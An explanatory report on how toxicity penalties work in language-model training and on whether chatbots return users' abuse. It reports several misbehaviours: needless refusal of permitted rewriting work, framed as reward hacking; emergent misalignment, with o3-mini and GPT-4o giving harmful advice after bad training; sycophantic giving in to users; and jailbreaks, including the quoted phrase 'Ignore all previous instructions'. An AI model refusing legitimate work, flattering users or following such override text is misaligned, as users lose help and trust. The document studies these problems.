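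## How do penalties work in today's language models, and how much do they achieve?

Developers of later, much larger language models still combine a reward for replies that people like, a penalty for toxic ones and a KL term that keeps the language natural, as in these early chatbots. The main change is that the reward now often comes from a model of human preferences, or from another language model that applies written rules. All three terms fit into one formula with an exact solution, so developers can calculate what a penalty should achieve before training.

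### The objective and its solution

Take a conversation x and a possible reply y. Let r(x, y) be the *preference reward*, a number for how much people would like the reply, and let t(y) be its toxicity score. The weight λ sets how much toxicity counts, and the weight β sets how much it costs to move away from the original model, π₀. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of [r(x, y) − λt(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

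The average runs over the replies that π itself produces. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of ln π(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x). Jaques and colleagues used the same comparison of new and old probabilities, but here it covers the whole reply.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what goes wrong without the KL term. The best policy would then put all its probability on the single reply with the highest reward. This would happen even if the reward were a perfect measure of what people want, because giving any probability to the second-best reply lowers the average. A chatbot trained only to avoid toxicity would end up repeating whichever bland sentence the classifier scored lowest. With the KL term, the best policy is

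π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z,

where R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λt(y) and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies each reply's old probability by the exponential of its reward divided by the KL weight, and then rescales. As the title of their paper suggests, Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

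Suppose that in a certain conversation 5% of the original model's replies have a toxicity score of 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. People like all the replies equally, so r makes no difference. The toxicity weight λ is 2 and the KL weight β is 0.5. Before rescaling, the two groups of replies come to

toxic: 0.05 × e^(−2 × 0.9 / 0.5) = 0.05 × 0.0273 = 0.0014

other: 0.95 × e^(−2 × 0.1 / 0.5) = 0.95 × 0.6703 = 0.6368.

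The toxic share is now 0.0014 / (0.0014 + 0.6368), or about 0.2%, so toxic replies have become more than twenty times rarer.

Toxic replies have not disappeared, and no finite penalty will eliminate them, because the penalty enters the training target through an exponential, which is always greater than zero. A developer who wants toxic replies to have zero probability needs a different target. Korbak and colleagues describe one for a dialogue system that must never curse, in which every reply containing a curse word gets probability zero and the others keep their relative probabilities. That works for a short list of words. If a toxicity classifier replaced the list, any harmless reply it wrongly flagged would also get probability zero.

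The outcome also depends on how often the model returned insults originally. If it answered a certain insult with another 60% of the time, the same weights reduce this only to 5.8%. The preference reward can also offset the penalty. If people find the insults funny enough to earn one extra point of reward, the toxic share in the first example falls to 1.6% instead of 0.2%, and an extra 1.6 points cancels the penalty.

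An insult that the classifier fails to recognise is not penalised. If "nobody would miss you" scores 0.1, like the harmless replies, the formula raises its probability by about 5%, as it does theirs, because it gains a share of the probability that the recognised insults lose.

All of this describes the policy that training aims for, which real training may not reach. An update can only discourage a reply that the model has just produced, and once 0.2% of replies are toxic, a batch of 500 contains about one. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this with RePULSe, which trains a second model to find the worst replies so that the first can learn to avoid them. In a small experiment with a toxicity classifier as the reward, RePULSe and ordinary reinforcement learning reached nearly the same average reward, but RePULSe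 left the model less likely to produce the worst outputs. Average reward is therefore a poor measure of how often a model produces rare insults.

### Ways to apply the penalty

The simplest method is to put the classifier's score directly into the reward and train with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. PPO differs from the REINFORCE updates of the 2019 experiment mainly in limiting how much each update can change the model. For each word, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the one before the update, and it gives no further credit for pushing this ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. This prevents a few replies with extreme scores from wrecking the model. PPO usually also trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that a reply counts as good only if it does better than expected. This set-up suits a developer who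 has a usable classifier but no human comparisons of replies. It has become a standard exercise, and *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) tests a new training method on it, following an example that Hugging Face provides with its software.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is popular because it saves memory by doing without the second network. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This discards the absolute size of the toxicity scores. Suppose four otherwise equally good replies have toxicity scores of 0.9 (an insult), 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The insult gets −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58. Scores of 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give the same results, so the update discourages a harmless reply as strongly as an insult. Other rewards dilute this effect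 because their differences also enter the standard deviation.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, used GRPO to train models to rewrite toxic comments politely. Their reward is the new text's similarity to the original comment plus a weighted term for the classifier's probability that the new text is non-toxic. The 2019 chatbot had a similar pair of rewards, which conflicted when a user was abusive. Rewriting, by contrast, requires similarity, because the new version should make the same point.

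Choosing the weight λ is awkward, since the same value has different effects on different models. To bring the toxic share down to 1%, the developer in the example above would need a λ of about 1.0 where the share starts at 5%, and about 3.1 where it starts at 60%. The alternative is to fix a limit on toxicity and let the weight adjust itself. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, do this for reward hacking, and the same rule would work for toxicity. If T is the average toxicity of recent replies, c is the limit and α is a step size, the program keeps updating the weight by

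λ ← max(0, λ + α(T − c)).

The weight rises while toxicity is above the limit and falls once it is below. This helps a developer who knows what rate is acceptable but not what weight would produce it. The limit applies only to an average, though. If 5% of users are abusive and the model insults 15% of them and nobody else, only 0.75% of all users are insulted. That meets a 1% limit even though the model handles abuse fairly badly.

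*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) presents a method of the same name, meant to provide the benefits of a reward without the instability of PPO. The model writes continuations of many sentence openings, Perspective scores them, and the program sorts them into five equal groups from most to least toxic, each with its own marker. The model then learns by ordinary imitation to produce the text that belongs with each marker, with a KL term to keep it close to the original model. To get clean text, Lu and colleagues put the marker of the least toxic group in front of the prompt. The cycle then repeats with new continuations. Toxic text is useful in training because it teaches the model what the other markers mean, but presumably anyone who could insert the marker of the most toxic group would get toxic text back.

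### Rewards from preferences and from written rules

A classifier that receives only the reply can't penalise polite agreement with abuse. A reward model trained on human comparisons can, because it receives the conversation as well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. For every pair, with y₊ the preferred reply and y₋ the other, OpenAI trained the reward model to reduce

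−ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

where σ is the function that squeezes a classifier's total into the range from 0 to 1. The difference in reward then predicts how often people will prefer one reply to the other. If 95% of them prefer a calm reply to an insult, the difference should be about 2.9, which is more than the 1.6 that the toxicity penalty contributed in the worked example. If only 60% do, because the insult is funny, the difference is 0.4.

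Training on human preferences suits a developer who wants a better assistant overall and regards rudeness as one fault among many. But it penalises toxicity only as much as the people ranking the replies do. For InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness, even when a user's request was potentially harmful.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but skips the separate reward model. It relies on the exact solution given above. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

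R(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z.

Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's. DPO uses the remaining difference in the reward model's loss. The update therefore raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the original model and lowers that of the rejected one. DPO is simpler to run than PPO, and researchers who study what training does inside a model often choose it.

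Written rules are better when a developer wants to specify conduct in detail or expects to change the rules later. A language model grades each reply against the rules, and the grade becomes part of the reward. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-safeguard models classify content against whatever policy a developer supplies.

Graders of this kind can strongly shape a model's behaviour, even when their instructions are bad. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used them to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. One grader rewarded accurate answers and the other rewarded inaccurate ones, in areas such as law and car maintenance. Nearly all the models came to earn close to the maximum reward. Many of those rewarded for inaccuracy also began to recommend harmful or illegal acts in reply to unrelated questions. Nothing in the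 grader's instructions called for this, so developers can't assume that a mistake in the rules will affect only the behaviour the rules cover.

### What the penalty achieved in 2022

Researchers usually test these methods on RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues took from web text. The model writes 25 continuations of each opening, as GPT-2 did in their study. The *expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among the 25, averaged over all the openings. The *toxicity probability* is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 reaches 0.5. Because both measures use the worst of 25 continuations, they are far higher than the rate for a single reply. Some studies use only a "challenge" set of 1,199 openings that tend to draw extremely toxic text, which raises their figures further.

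Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 85,000 of the openings, once with Quark and once with PPO and a KL term. They tested both versions on 10,000 other openings, all non-toxic, and on story-writing prompts. *Perplexity* here measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, and low values suggest fluent writing.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Toxicity probability, story prompts | Perplexity |
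|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.47 |

If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, these toxicity probabilities would mean that 2.9% of GPT-2's continuations were toxic, compared with 0.18% for PPO and 0.14% for Quark. This reduction is about as large as the one in the worked example, and it carried over to prompts of a kind the models had not been trained on.

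Perspective both supplied the reward and scored the results in this experiment, so the human ratings are a valuable check. When raters compared pairs of texts continuing the RealToxicityPrompts openings, they found Quark's less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. Between Quark and PPO, they found each less toxic in 12% of pairs. The penalty clearly reduced toxicity in the raters' judgment too, but less dramatically than Perspective's scores suggest. One reason is that most individual GPT-2 texts were already harmless, so the texts in many pairs differed little in toxicity.

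InstructGPT's results were more mixed. OpenAI compared it with GPT-3, the model it was trained from, and had people rate the output for 1,729 of the openings. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

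This pattern makes sense because OpenAI had rewarded InstructGPT for doing what users asked, and it did so whether they asked for courtesy or abuse. Without any instruction, the training made no difference to toxicity, and this is the most relevant result for a chatbot facing an abusive user. The least toxic model in the comparison had only imitated replies written by the contractors. Raters also liked its output least, and OpenAI suspects that it often wrote very short or degenerate text.

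Both experiments used models from before ChatGPT and tested how they continued sentences such as "I cant believe the people of...". A model can do well on this test and still insult a user who insults it first, because the test doesn't include a user.

### Newer results and their costs

The rewriting experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how much a penalty can add to a more recent model. They used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. When they trained it to imitate a full set of human rewrites, a separate classifier rated 86% of its output non-toxic. When they used only a fifth of the human rewrites and then applied GRPO, the figure was 96%, about the same as for the human rewrites.

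The figure was only 71% on comments from another dataset, which contained links, usernames and emoji, but that was still better than the 64% from imitation alone. Yu and colleagues say that their models handle implicit toxicity badly because the training data contained few examples of it. The formula predicts this weakness for insults with low scores. The models' task was to clean up somebody else's comment, so the results don't show how they would behave in an argument with its writer.

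Fluency was slightly lower with GRPO. A classifier of grammatical acceptability passed 93% of sentences from the Llama model trained by imitation and 88% from the model trained with GRPO, a rate that again matched the human rewrites. The reward had no term for fluency, and Yu and colleagues credit the KL term and PPO-style limits on each update with preventing a larger drop.

DPO can do more damage to a model's general language ability. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, applied it to four models and tested them on the challenge set. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they measured perplexity by how poorly the model itself predicts Wikipedia text, so a rise means that the model has become worse at predicting ordinary language, regardless of what its own output looks like.

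| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 22 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 7 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 100 | 172 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 5.8 | 7.5 |

Toxicity fell by about half or more in all four models. Perplexity barely changed for GPT-2 but doubled for Llama. Another measure, the overlap between the model's text and real Wikipedia sentences, hardly changed for any of them, so the damage may be less serious than the perplexity suggests. Still, a method that seems to do almost no harm to GPT-2 may do more to a better model.

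How much variety and fluency the model loses also depends on the training method. *RL-IF* (2026) compared its own version of reinforcement learning, RINSE, with the ordinary version once both had reached the same toxicity, which is a fairer test than comparing a mild treatment with a harsh one. With RINSE, 79% of the two-word sequences in the output were distinct, compared with 72% for the ordinary version. Perplexity was also lower, at 43 against 51, though the margins of error overlap.

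Developers can also reduce toxicity without retraining by editing a model's internal activity while it writes, but the same trade-off appears. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) found it consistently across four models. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), the largest useful reduction was 14.8%, with perplexity up by 1.86. With a stronger edit, perplexity rose by more than 9,000 and measured toxicity fell to zero because the model was writing gibberish. This model would have ranked best on toxicity alone, so fluency has to be measured as well.

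Another problem is needless refusal. Refusals are almost never toxic, so a toxicity penalty does nothing to discourage them, and only the other parts of the reward can. Llama 3.1, as Meta released it, refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 toxic comments (41%) in the test by Yu and colleagues, although it was asked to make them polite. With five worked examples in the prompt, it still refused 213. Training with GRPO, without imitation training first, reduced the number to 99, presumably because a refusal bears little resemblance to the original comment and so earned a low similarity reward. Beigi and colleagues class over-cautious refusal as a form of reward hacking, alongside padding answers to make them longer. This seems right, since a model can appear safe simply by refusing everything.

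However, OpenAI's results suggest that better training can make a model safer and reduce needless refusals at the same time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from testers trying to provoke it, while also refusing fewer harmless requests. The comparison covers unsafe requests in general, so it doesn't give a rate for hate or harassment.

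### Suppressed or removed?

A policy that solves the formula can still give every reply the original model could, only with a different probability. This suggests that training suppresses toxic language without removing the ability to produce it. But a formula about probabilities doesn't determine what happens inside the network, so researchers have also examined the network itself.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. When a neuron in certain layers of such a model is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its *value vector*, to the model's running computation, which makes some words more likely. Lee and colleagues found value vectors that promote swear words and insults. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, which lowered its average toxicity on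 the challenge set from 0.453 to 0.208.

DPO barely changed any part of the model, including the toxic value vectors. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift that kept the toxic neurons less active on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text instead of removing it, and they restored the original level of toxicity without retraining the model. They suspect this happens because the KL term discourages large changes.

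Yang and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from that study, later found the explanation incomplete. In each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to the activity they had after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons fully explained the drop in toxicity, this should have reproduced all of it, but it reproduced only between 2.5% and 24%, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in these layers. In each model, slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, with a net reduction. This changes the account of how suppression works, but it doesn't support the idea that training removes toxicity from the model, since the value vectors were again nearly identical before and after training.

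Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found something comparable in GPT-4o, a far more capable model. After they trained it on bad advice in one area, such as health or car maintenance, it gave malicious or illegal advice on unrelated subjects. To find out what had changed, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had become more active in all the models that behaved this way. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced the bad behaviour, and weakening it in a retrained model suppressed that behaviour.

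"Toxic" describes a character here, and Wang and colleagues measured harmful intentions and advice, not rudeness, so their results bear on insults only by analogy. Still, the feature was present in the original GPT-4o and could be strengthened, even though the model had been through OpenAI's safety training. Good behaviour was just as easy to restore. After training on insecure computer code had made the model misbehave, 200 harmless examples undid the effect. If a few hundred examples can switch a behaviour off, they are unlikely to erase everything the model learned about it.

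In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates the features most closely tied to bad behaviour, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A developer could hardly filter out all such text before training, because it includes a lot of ordinary fiction and much of it would score low for toxicity.

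Filtering training data more strictly might not help. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 1 billion parameters on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then applied several methods of reducing toxicity and used Perspective to score the output's toxicity from 0 to 100.

| Share of 4chan text | No further training | After DPO |
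|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.15 | 29.67 |
| 10% | 46.08 | 13.02 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic at first, as the GPT-2 experiments of 2020 would suggest. After DPO, it was less than half as toxic as the model trained only on clean text. The benefit levelled off at around 10% 4chan text and shrank at 20%. It was also much smaller when the further training was plain imitation instead of DPO. The toxicity score was then 28.00 without 4chan text and 25.78 with 10%.

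Li and colleagues explain this by how the models represent toxicity. A model trained on little toxic language has no distinct internal direction for it, so any change that suppresses toxicity also disturbs other things. More examples make the direction clearer, so training can suppress toxicity with less disturbance. In support, they found that simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity were better at telling toxic from harmless text when the model had trained on 4chan.

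The finding comes from very small models, and it would be rash to add 4chan to a commercial assistant's training data because of it. A model trained on such data also behaves worse than usual if somebody undoes the later training. But the finding weakens the case for making the removal of toxic training data the goal. The models with more of this data were also better at recognising toxic text, which matters because a chatbot that can't recognise abuse is unlikely to respond to it sensibly.

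## Do chatbots give back the abuse they receive?

Dinan and colleagues quote an estimate that between 5 and 30 percent of what users write to chatbots is abusive. If that is right, even a slight tendency to return the abuse would produce many toxic replies. Abuse appears to be much less common in conversations with more recent language models, although the figure depends heavily on what counts as abuse and who is using the chatbot.

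### How often users are abusive

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, examined 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models and estimated that users mistreated the model in 0.9% of their messages. The conversations took place between April and August 2023 on Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site, where people try out and compare models.

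The researchers used two detectors. One is a list of word patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. The other is OpenAI's moderation classifier, from which they used the flags for harassment and hate. Together, the detectors flagged 3% of messages, but most of the flags were false alarms. A user might, for example, have been quoting an insult or asking for a translation of one. Zeng and colleagues therefore had a language model judge samples of the flagged messages, and scaled down the counts based on its judgments.

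| Flagged by | Messages | Share judged genuine | Estimated genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Moderation flags only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |

The last column adds up to 13,470 of the 1,498,473 messages that users sent, which is the 0.9%.

The two detectors barely agree, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. "Ignore all previous instructions" puts pressure on the model but contains no toxic words for the moderation classifier to flag. A request for a racist joke is toxic but doesn't attack the model, and such requests were the most common kind of message that only the moderation classifier flagged. Measuring abuse of chatbots with moderation flags alone therefore mostly captures other kinds of messages.

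Even the 0.9% is a poor guide to how often people insult chatbots. The researchers estimate that jailbreaks account for 0.35% of messages and pressure to produce sexual content for 0.32%, which leaves fairly little for insults and threats. But the detectors also miss some misconduct. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found misconduct of some kind in 4. That sample is far too small for an estimate, but the true rate of misconduct could be well above 0.9%.

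A newer figure is much higher. TechRadar's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026) reports that 33% of American users in data from the company Searchable had sworn at or insulted their chatbot between September 2025 and September 2026. These users had chosen to share their messages, and swearing at a chatbot is a looser standard than abusing it. The two figures are also compatible, because the newer one is a share of users and the earlier one is a share of messages. Somebody who sends 45 messages, each with a 0.9% chance of being abusive, has about a one in three chance of sending at least one abusive message.

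Insults tend to come late in a conversation. In the 2023 data, among conversations with at least twelve user messages, insults, threats and swearing rose from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages, which looks like mounting frustration. An experiment that starts with an insult would miss the more usual situation, where the conversation has been going badly for some time. Jailbreaks and aggressive demands were instead most common in a user's first message (1.14%) and about half as common in the second (0.53%), perhaps because people arrived with a prompt ready to paste. All these rates include the false alarms, so the trends are more informative than the levels.

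### Do chatbots bring it on themselves?

Some models received far more abuse than others. The moderation classifier flagged harassment or hate from the user in 0.54% of conversations with Claude 1, an early assistant from Anthropic, and in 7.21% of those with FastChat-T5, a small open model. One possible explanation is that FastChat-T5 provoked people.

To check, Zeng and colleagues separated users' first messages, written before the model had said anything, from their later ones. The rates for first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, while those for later messages ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. Part of the difference came from people pasting in the same prompts, but first messages still varied more after the researchers removed the duplicates. So most of the variation reflects who uses a model, and very little of it need have anything to do with how the model behaves. (The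 comparison relies on moderation flags, so it probably says more about who sends toxic requests than about who insults the model.)

Users were more often hostile after a model apologised. The word patterns flagged 3.16% of users' next messages as hostile after an apology, compared with 1.66% after other replies. After adjustment for refusals, reply length and a few other factors, the odds of hostility were 1.56 times as high after an apology by the word patterns, and 2.19 times as high by the moderation flags. This is partly because users who are already hostile tend to stay hostile. Adjusting for the previous message as well lowered the ratios to 1.25 and 1.64.

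Across 24 models, however, those that apologised more received less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47. Both results can be true because a well-trained assistant may apologise readily and also make fewer mistakes, which gives its users less to be angry about. Within a single conversation, an apology often means that something has just gone wrong.

Zeng and colleagues suspect that empty apologies annoy people. In a sample of actual apologies, 57% only deflected the complaint. Their explanation is plausible, but a failed answer could cause both the apology and the anger, and they accept that only an experiment could settle the question. Until someone runs one, these figures don't justify training a chatbot not to apologise.

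### Rude users and toxic replies

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of what users and chatbots write. It covers 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links between April 2023 and October 2025. The paper scores both user messages and chatbot replies with OpenAI's moderation classifier and with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier from Unitary. The table gives the percentage of user messages and of replies that each classified as toxic.

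| Platform | Users, Detoxify | Replies, Detoxify | Users, OpenAI | Replies, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Perplexity | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 5.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemini | 4.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude | 5.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| All | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Detoxify flags users as toxic more than twice as often as chatbots, while OpenAI's classifier flags chatbots slightly more often. Yan and colleagues also set a very low threshold for Detoxify, counting any score above 0.1 as toxic, and Claude's figures come from only 946 conversations. For these reasons, the table is a poor basis for ranking the platforms.

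Yan and colleagues then tested whether chatbots mirror their users' toxicity. For each conversation, they averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and, separately, those of the replies. On all five platforms, conversations with more toxic user messages tended to have more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. The researchers conclude that more toxic users elicit more toxic replies.

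That is true in a sense, but it is weak evidence of retaliation. Both averages also rise when a user asks for a violent story and gets one, or pastes in a nasty message for help understanding it. Averages over a whole conversation also ignore the order of messages, so they can't show who started. About nine in ten conversations contained nothing that either classifier would call toxic, so the rank correlation mostly measures the order of harmless ones. A discussion of a murder trial, for example, would presumably rank above a cake recipe on both the user's side and the chatbot's. For ChatGPT, Detoxify's correlation was 0.66 by rank but only 0.30 when calculated from the scores themselves.

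### Why a text predictor matches its context

There is still good reason to expect a language model to mirror abuse. It has learned from conversations in which people often answer insults with insults, and the probability of each word in its reply depends on all the text before it, including the user's latest message.

Invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 2% of the conversations in the training data are quarrels, in which half of all lines are insults, and that elsewhere only one line in 200 is. With nothing to go on, the chance that a line is an insult is

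0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0149,

or about 1.5%. Now suppose that the first line is an insult. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this conversation is a quarrel rises from 2% to

(0.02 × 0.5) / 0.0149 = 0.67.

The chance that the next line is also an insult is therefore about 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.005, or 34%. After two insults in a row, the conversation is almost certainly a quarrel, and the chance of a third is 50%. The predicted chance of an insult has risen from 1.5% to 34% to 50% without anything resembling anger in the calculation.

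Developers then train the model further on conversations in which one party stays helpful and polite, often with a penalty for toxic replies. This weakens the tendency but may not eliminate it. The formula for the penalised policy implies that the same penalty leaves more insults in conversations where the original model was most likely to produce them. Some training strengthens mirroring, as the 2019 chatbot's reward for resembling the user's message could have done. Training on human preferences may strengthen the mirroring of opinions in particular. Zeng and colleagues cite research in which assistants trained this way gave in when users pushed back, even when the users were wrong.

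### Agreeing with abuse

A model that matches opinions will agree with some abusive ones. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Just Say No* with ToxiChat, a collection of 2,000 Reddit discussions. They had DialoGPT, which Microsoft had trained on Reddit conversations, and GPT-3 each add a reply to every discussion. Five crowd workers then labelled every comment as offensive or safe, and recorded whether it agreed or disagreed with each earlier comment or took no side.

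Reddit users' replies agreed with 42% of offensive comments and only 13% of safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment often don't reply, so the replies come disproportionately from its supporters and don't necessarily show what most users thought. A model trained on replies learns nothing from the people who stayed silent. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

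These percentages are based on rough labels. Workers agreed poorly on who was siding with whom (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22), and a reply counted as agreeing if only two of the five workers said so. But the combined labels matched well with those of a trained annotator who carefully relabelled 40 discussions.

The researchers also tried to reduce agreement. They trained DialoGPT further on replies that classifiers had marked as both inoffensive and neutral towards the previous comment. They compared this version with the original and with Blender, a chatbot that Facebook had trained on Reddit and then on 5,000 polite conversations between crowd workers. Two annotators judged each model's replies to 250 discussions that ended in an offensive comment.

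| Model | Offensive replies | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% |
| Blender | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| DialoGPT, further trained | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% |

Blender was the least offensive of these models, but it also agreed the most. Its replies were mostly benign and sympathetic, and they often began with "I know right?", which endorses the previous message even if that message insulted an ethnic group. Polite training conversations had taught it to be supportive, but apparently not when to withhold support. A penalty based on a toxicity classifier that receives only the reply would rarely have applied to this kind of agreement.

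Filtering out bad language also failed to prevent offensive replies that contained no profanity. DialoGPT's developers had removed discussions with offensive phrases from its training data, and only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of those by Reddit users.

Further training on neutral replies cut agreement by about a fifth and offensive replies by more than a quarter. However, the model mostly learned to take no side, which is a modest improvement when somebody is being cruel about a third person.

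These are old models, and none of them had the kind of training that today's assistants receive. GPT-3's prompt introduced the text as a conversation between several people on Reddit, and the model wrote the next comment rather than replying as an assistant. The results show what models absorb from such data, but they don't measure how often a current assistant agrees with abuse.

### ChatGPT in a parking dispute

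A more recent experiment on retaliation has the same feature, though the headlines about it didn't mention this. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) used five real arguments over parking, filmed and posted on YouTube. Working through the transcripts line by line, they gave ChatGPT the latest line, everything the people had said before it and some background, and asked for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another. They then compared each response with what the person had actually said.

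As linguists, Tantucci and Culpeper wanted to test a principle that they had proposed for human conversation, that people feel pressure to match each other's politeness or rudeness. They scored the rudeness of every line as

2 × formulae + rude words + personal address + length.

A formula is a conventional pattern of insult or threat, such as "you are a…" followed by an insulting noun. Personal address adds 1 if the line is directed at "you". Length is the number of words, in standard deviations from the average. Before length is counted, "Idiot!" scores 3 (2 for the formula and 1 for the word) and "you idiot" scores 4. The score measures how much effort somebody puts into recognisable rudeness, not how hurtful the line is. Sarcasm adds nothing to the score, so the researchers counted it separately.

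| | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average rudeness score | 1.04 | 1.57 |
| Rude words per line | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Lines with sarcasm or other implied rudeness | 27% | 9% |

ChatGPT's lines were milder overall and contained about a third as many rude words. The difference in average rudeness is not very certain (the paper gives its lower limit as 0.04 in one place and 0.08 in another), but the difference in vocabulary is clearer. At the car park, a real man swore at length at a driver, but ChatGPT's line for him was "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate". In the same dispute, ChatGPT made a woman ruder than she had been. She had said "Excuse me" to the man who was filming and asked him to move, but ChatGPT had her tell him to get a grip.

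The chatbot's lines became ruder as the disputes went on, by 0.08 points per turn. Late in one dispute, it produced "I swear I'll key your fucking car", which the press quoted widely. Tantucci and Culpeper read the trend as evidence that sustained rudeness can override a model's safeguards. They also argue that developers face an inescapable dilemma, because a system built to imitate people will also imitate their conflicts.

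The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because nobody was insulting ChatGPT. It had to predict what a furious motorist would say next, and a polite line would often have been the wrong answer. The researchers say they asked it to respond for itself rather than reproduce human conversations, but the prompt named the speaker whose line it had to write. ChatGPT's explanations of its choices fit this reading, since they describe the speakers as other people, noting for example that one of them "mocks A with sarcasm". At some points it also asked for confirmation that the insults were for academic work.

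The rising trend also has a simpler explanation. ChatGPT received the real transcript at every step, and the people in it were getting angrier, so ChatGPT had to produce angrier lines to predict theirs well. The researchers found no clear difference between ChatGPT and the people in how closely each line matched the rudeness of the one before it. They take this as a sign that ChatGPT reciprocated as people do, but the estimate (0.10, with a range from −0.44 to 0.65) is too imprecise to establish this.

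The publicity claimed more than the paper did. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* said that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The experiment did not involve revenge, or learning in the sense of a lasting change to the model. Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, did note that ChatGPT had been less impolite than the people. OpenAI told Desmarais that the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available, and that the company had since updated its default systems and made them more reliable in long conversations. The results do come from an older model, but OpenAI's statement is not evidence of how the newer ones behave.

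The experiment does show that safety training had not removed ChatGPT's ability to write insults and threats, and that a fairly innocent request could bring them out. This is a concern for anyone who wants a model to play characters or draft a reply in a quarrel. A 2025 study by Quan and Chen, cited by Tantucci and Culpeper, is more relevant to a user who loses patience with ChatGPT. Quan and Chen were rude to ChatGPT directly, and it became less engaged than it was with polite users, but not clearly impolite.

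### Two models and an insult

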